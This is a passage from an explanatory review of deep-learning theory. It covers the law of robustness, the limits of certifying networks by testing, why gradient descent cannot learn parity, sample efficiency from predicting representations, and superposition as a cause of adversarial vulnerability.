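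The bound is close to the best possible, because n(d + 1) numbers are enough to store every training example and its label. With those numbers, a smooth function can have a small bump of the right height at each example and be zero elsewhere. That function would be useless on new pictures, so a smooth fit does not guarantee good answers.

The law also assumes that the labels are noisy and that the network's training error falls below the noise level, so its conclusion may not hold if training stops earlier.

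Bubeck and Sellke call their application to real data highly speculative. For handwritten digits, they replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, since real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. This gives an estimate of 1 million to 10 million parameters for a robust network. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet's 14 million images, they guess an effective dimension in the thousands and get 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion.

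However, they also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40. Multiplying that by the dataset's 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had. The law therefore can't show that networks in 2021 were too small to be robust on ImageNet.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the same bound holds for data with more extreme values than isoperimetry allows, provided that the number of parameters is not much larger than the number of examples. For far larger networks, the paper proves only that a smooth fit needs about n × √d parameters, rather than about n × d. It also cites a proof that one simple kind of network, with random features, stays fragile at any size, so even where robustness requires a large network, size alone may not be enough.

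### Why passing every test does not certify a network

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for some data, a network can be unstable on later examples even if a developer has checked that small changes do not alter its answer on any test example.

They also proved that a network can make no errors on its training or test data but be unstable on nearly half of that data. Another network with the same design is just as accurate and is stable on all of it. The two can have almost identical weights, so neither the training loss nor a penalty on large weights distinguishes them.

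The construction places some examples at the corners of a box whose surface is the boundary between two answers. At the corner of a square, three-quarters of small random steps lead outside. At the corner of a cube, seven-eighths do, and in a box with hundreds of dimensions, one for each input, nearly all do. The network classifies all of these examples correctly, so checking its answers on the training data does not show that the boundary runs through them.

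Testing can put a likely upper limit on a network's failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. Passing 10,000 independent random checks is good evidence that the rate is below about 0.03%, provided that future examples come from the same source. But a network that is unstable on one example in a million would pass those checks 99% of the time, then meet about ten unstable examples in its next 10 million uses.

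Bastounis and colleagues prove that such data exist but do not show that photographs or medical scans resemble them. Their networks also end with a hard yes-or-no output. The researchers suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy, but checking every small change around an example takes a great deal of computation when the network has many inputs.

### A rule that gradients cannot find

Gradient descent can fail to learn a rule even when the network can represent it. The classic case is parity. Someone secretly picks some of d on-off switches, and the label depends on whether an odd or even number of the chosen switches are on. If any chosen switch is hidden, the others give no information about the label.

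Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks that were large enough to represent any such rule. Learning became harder as they added switches, and with about 30 switches the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. The training data contained enough information to identify the rule, since this can be done by solving equations from about 30 suitably varied examples.

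The proof measures how much the gradient depends on which rule is correct. There are 2^d possible parity rules, and any two of them are completely uncorrelated. The gradient depends on how the labels correlate with changes in the network's output, and no single pattern of changes can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated rules. Averaged over all the rules, the squared difference between the gradient for one rule and the average gradient is at most

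G² ÷ 2^d

where G limits how strongly the output responds to the weights. With 30 switches, the typical difference is at most G/32,768. With 100, it is about a million-billionth of G. The gradient is then practically the same whichever rule is correct, and a deeper or wider network does not change this.

The difficulty depends on the rule being unknown and on all combinations of switches being equally likely. With other input distributions, gradient methods can succeed. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves this for some functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently.

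Extra labels can also help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several pictures of sloping lines and asked whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. With enough pictures per question, a network trained only on the final answer made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received the slope of each line as a label learned the task in 2,500 steps.

### Predicting representations instead of tokens

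The amount of data a network needs can also depend on what it is trained to predict. Most language models predict tokens, but some networks predict their own internal representation of a hidden part of the input. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) proved in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* that predicting these representations can require far fewer examples than predicting tokens when the data have many levels of structure.

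The data come from an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts as one of v symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a short string of symbols, further rules replace each of those, and so on through L levels until only visible tokens remain. Each symbol has m possible replacements. To understand a sentence, a learner has to work out which strings are alternatives for the same hidden symbol.

Such strings appear in the same contexts, much as "cup" and "mug" do, so a learner can group them by what surrounds them. However, each unresolved rule between a string and the predicted token weakens the connection between them and multiplies the number of examples needed by m. A network that predicts tokens therefore has to detect weaker connections at each higher level, but one that predicts its own representations can treat each group it has found as a new symbol, so the next level is no harder to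 learn than the last.

The table gives the two formulas for v = 10 and m = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Levels | Predicting tokens: v × m^(L+1) | Predicting representations: v × m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31,250 | 1,250 |
| 6 | 781,250 | 1,250 |
| 8 | 19,531,250 | 1,250 |

In experiments with the same grammar, the number of examples needed grew as m^3.1 for a clustering program and m^2.9 for a neural network, close to the predicted m^3. Data2vec, an existing method that predicts its own representations, followed the same pattern.

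Korchinski and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why language models need so much more text than children do. The proof assumes that every sentence has the same tree structure, that replacements are equally common and that different hidden symbols have clearly different contexts. Real language meets none of these conditions exactly. The saving applies to learning structure, so it would not help a model learn a fact missing from its training text. Training both kinds of network on the same number of words of ordinary text would better test whether the theory explains the gap between models and children.

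### Whether the three faults share a cause

No theory yet explains all three faults. Simplicity bias may cause failures under both distribution shift and attack. A network that relies on one simple cue fails when that cue changes, and an attacker has to alter only that cue. In the pictures that joined digits to vehicles, 99.3% of the change that fooled one network was in the digit. However, simplicity bias explains failures under distribution shift only if natural shortcuts are simpler than the cues people use, as Shah and colleagues hypothesize.

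*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the problem to the training goal. Training for accuracy on familiar data rewards the use of any cue that predicts the answer, but a robust model must ignore cues that change between settings. The paper proposes relying on the causes of the answer, which only helps if developers can tell which cues are causes.

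The theories of learning suggest a connection between fragility and the need for data. Gradient descent quickly learns a cue that correlates directly with the answer, such as grass in the cow example. It gets little or no initial signal from a cue that needs two cuts, or from a single switch in a parity rule. In the artificial grammar, distant tokens give a signal so weak that only a large sample can reveal it. These results are similar, but no theorem derives one from another.

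Superposition, in which features share neurons, may link fragility to poor interpretability. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this link by forcing small networks to represent more categories than there were dimensions available. The directions for different categories then overlap, so a change to one affects the others. The team used these overlaps to calculate the most harmful change to an input. An ordinary search found changes in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When each category had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

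The overlaps also explained why attacks transfer between networks. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the categories in the training data were unrelated, because separately trained networks arranged them differently. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the team had predicted from the overlaps between categories. Across many attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten categories, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the categories cannot be the whole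 cause. The team concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to attack but is not necessary.

Strong weight decay had a similar effect to the narrow layer. As weight decay increased, the network used fewer dimensions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong weight decay also helped language models learn more from limited text, so using it to reduce the need for data might make models less robust. But the correlation measures how closely attacks follow the overlaps, not how often they succeed, and nobody has tested this trade-off in a large language model.

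Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. This would explain why adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, and also why they are less accurate, since a network with less superposition has room for fewer features. But some of their own robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition predicted, so how the features are arranged must matter too. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in large networks have one main function, superposition may also be less common than this explanation requires.
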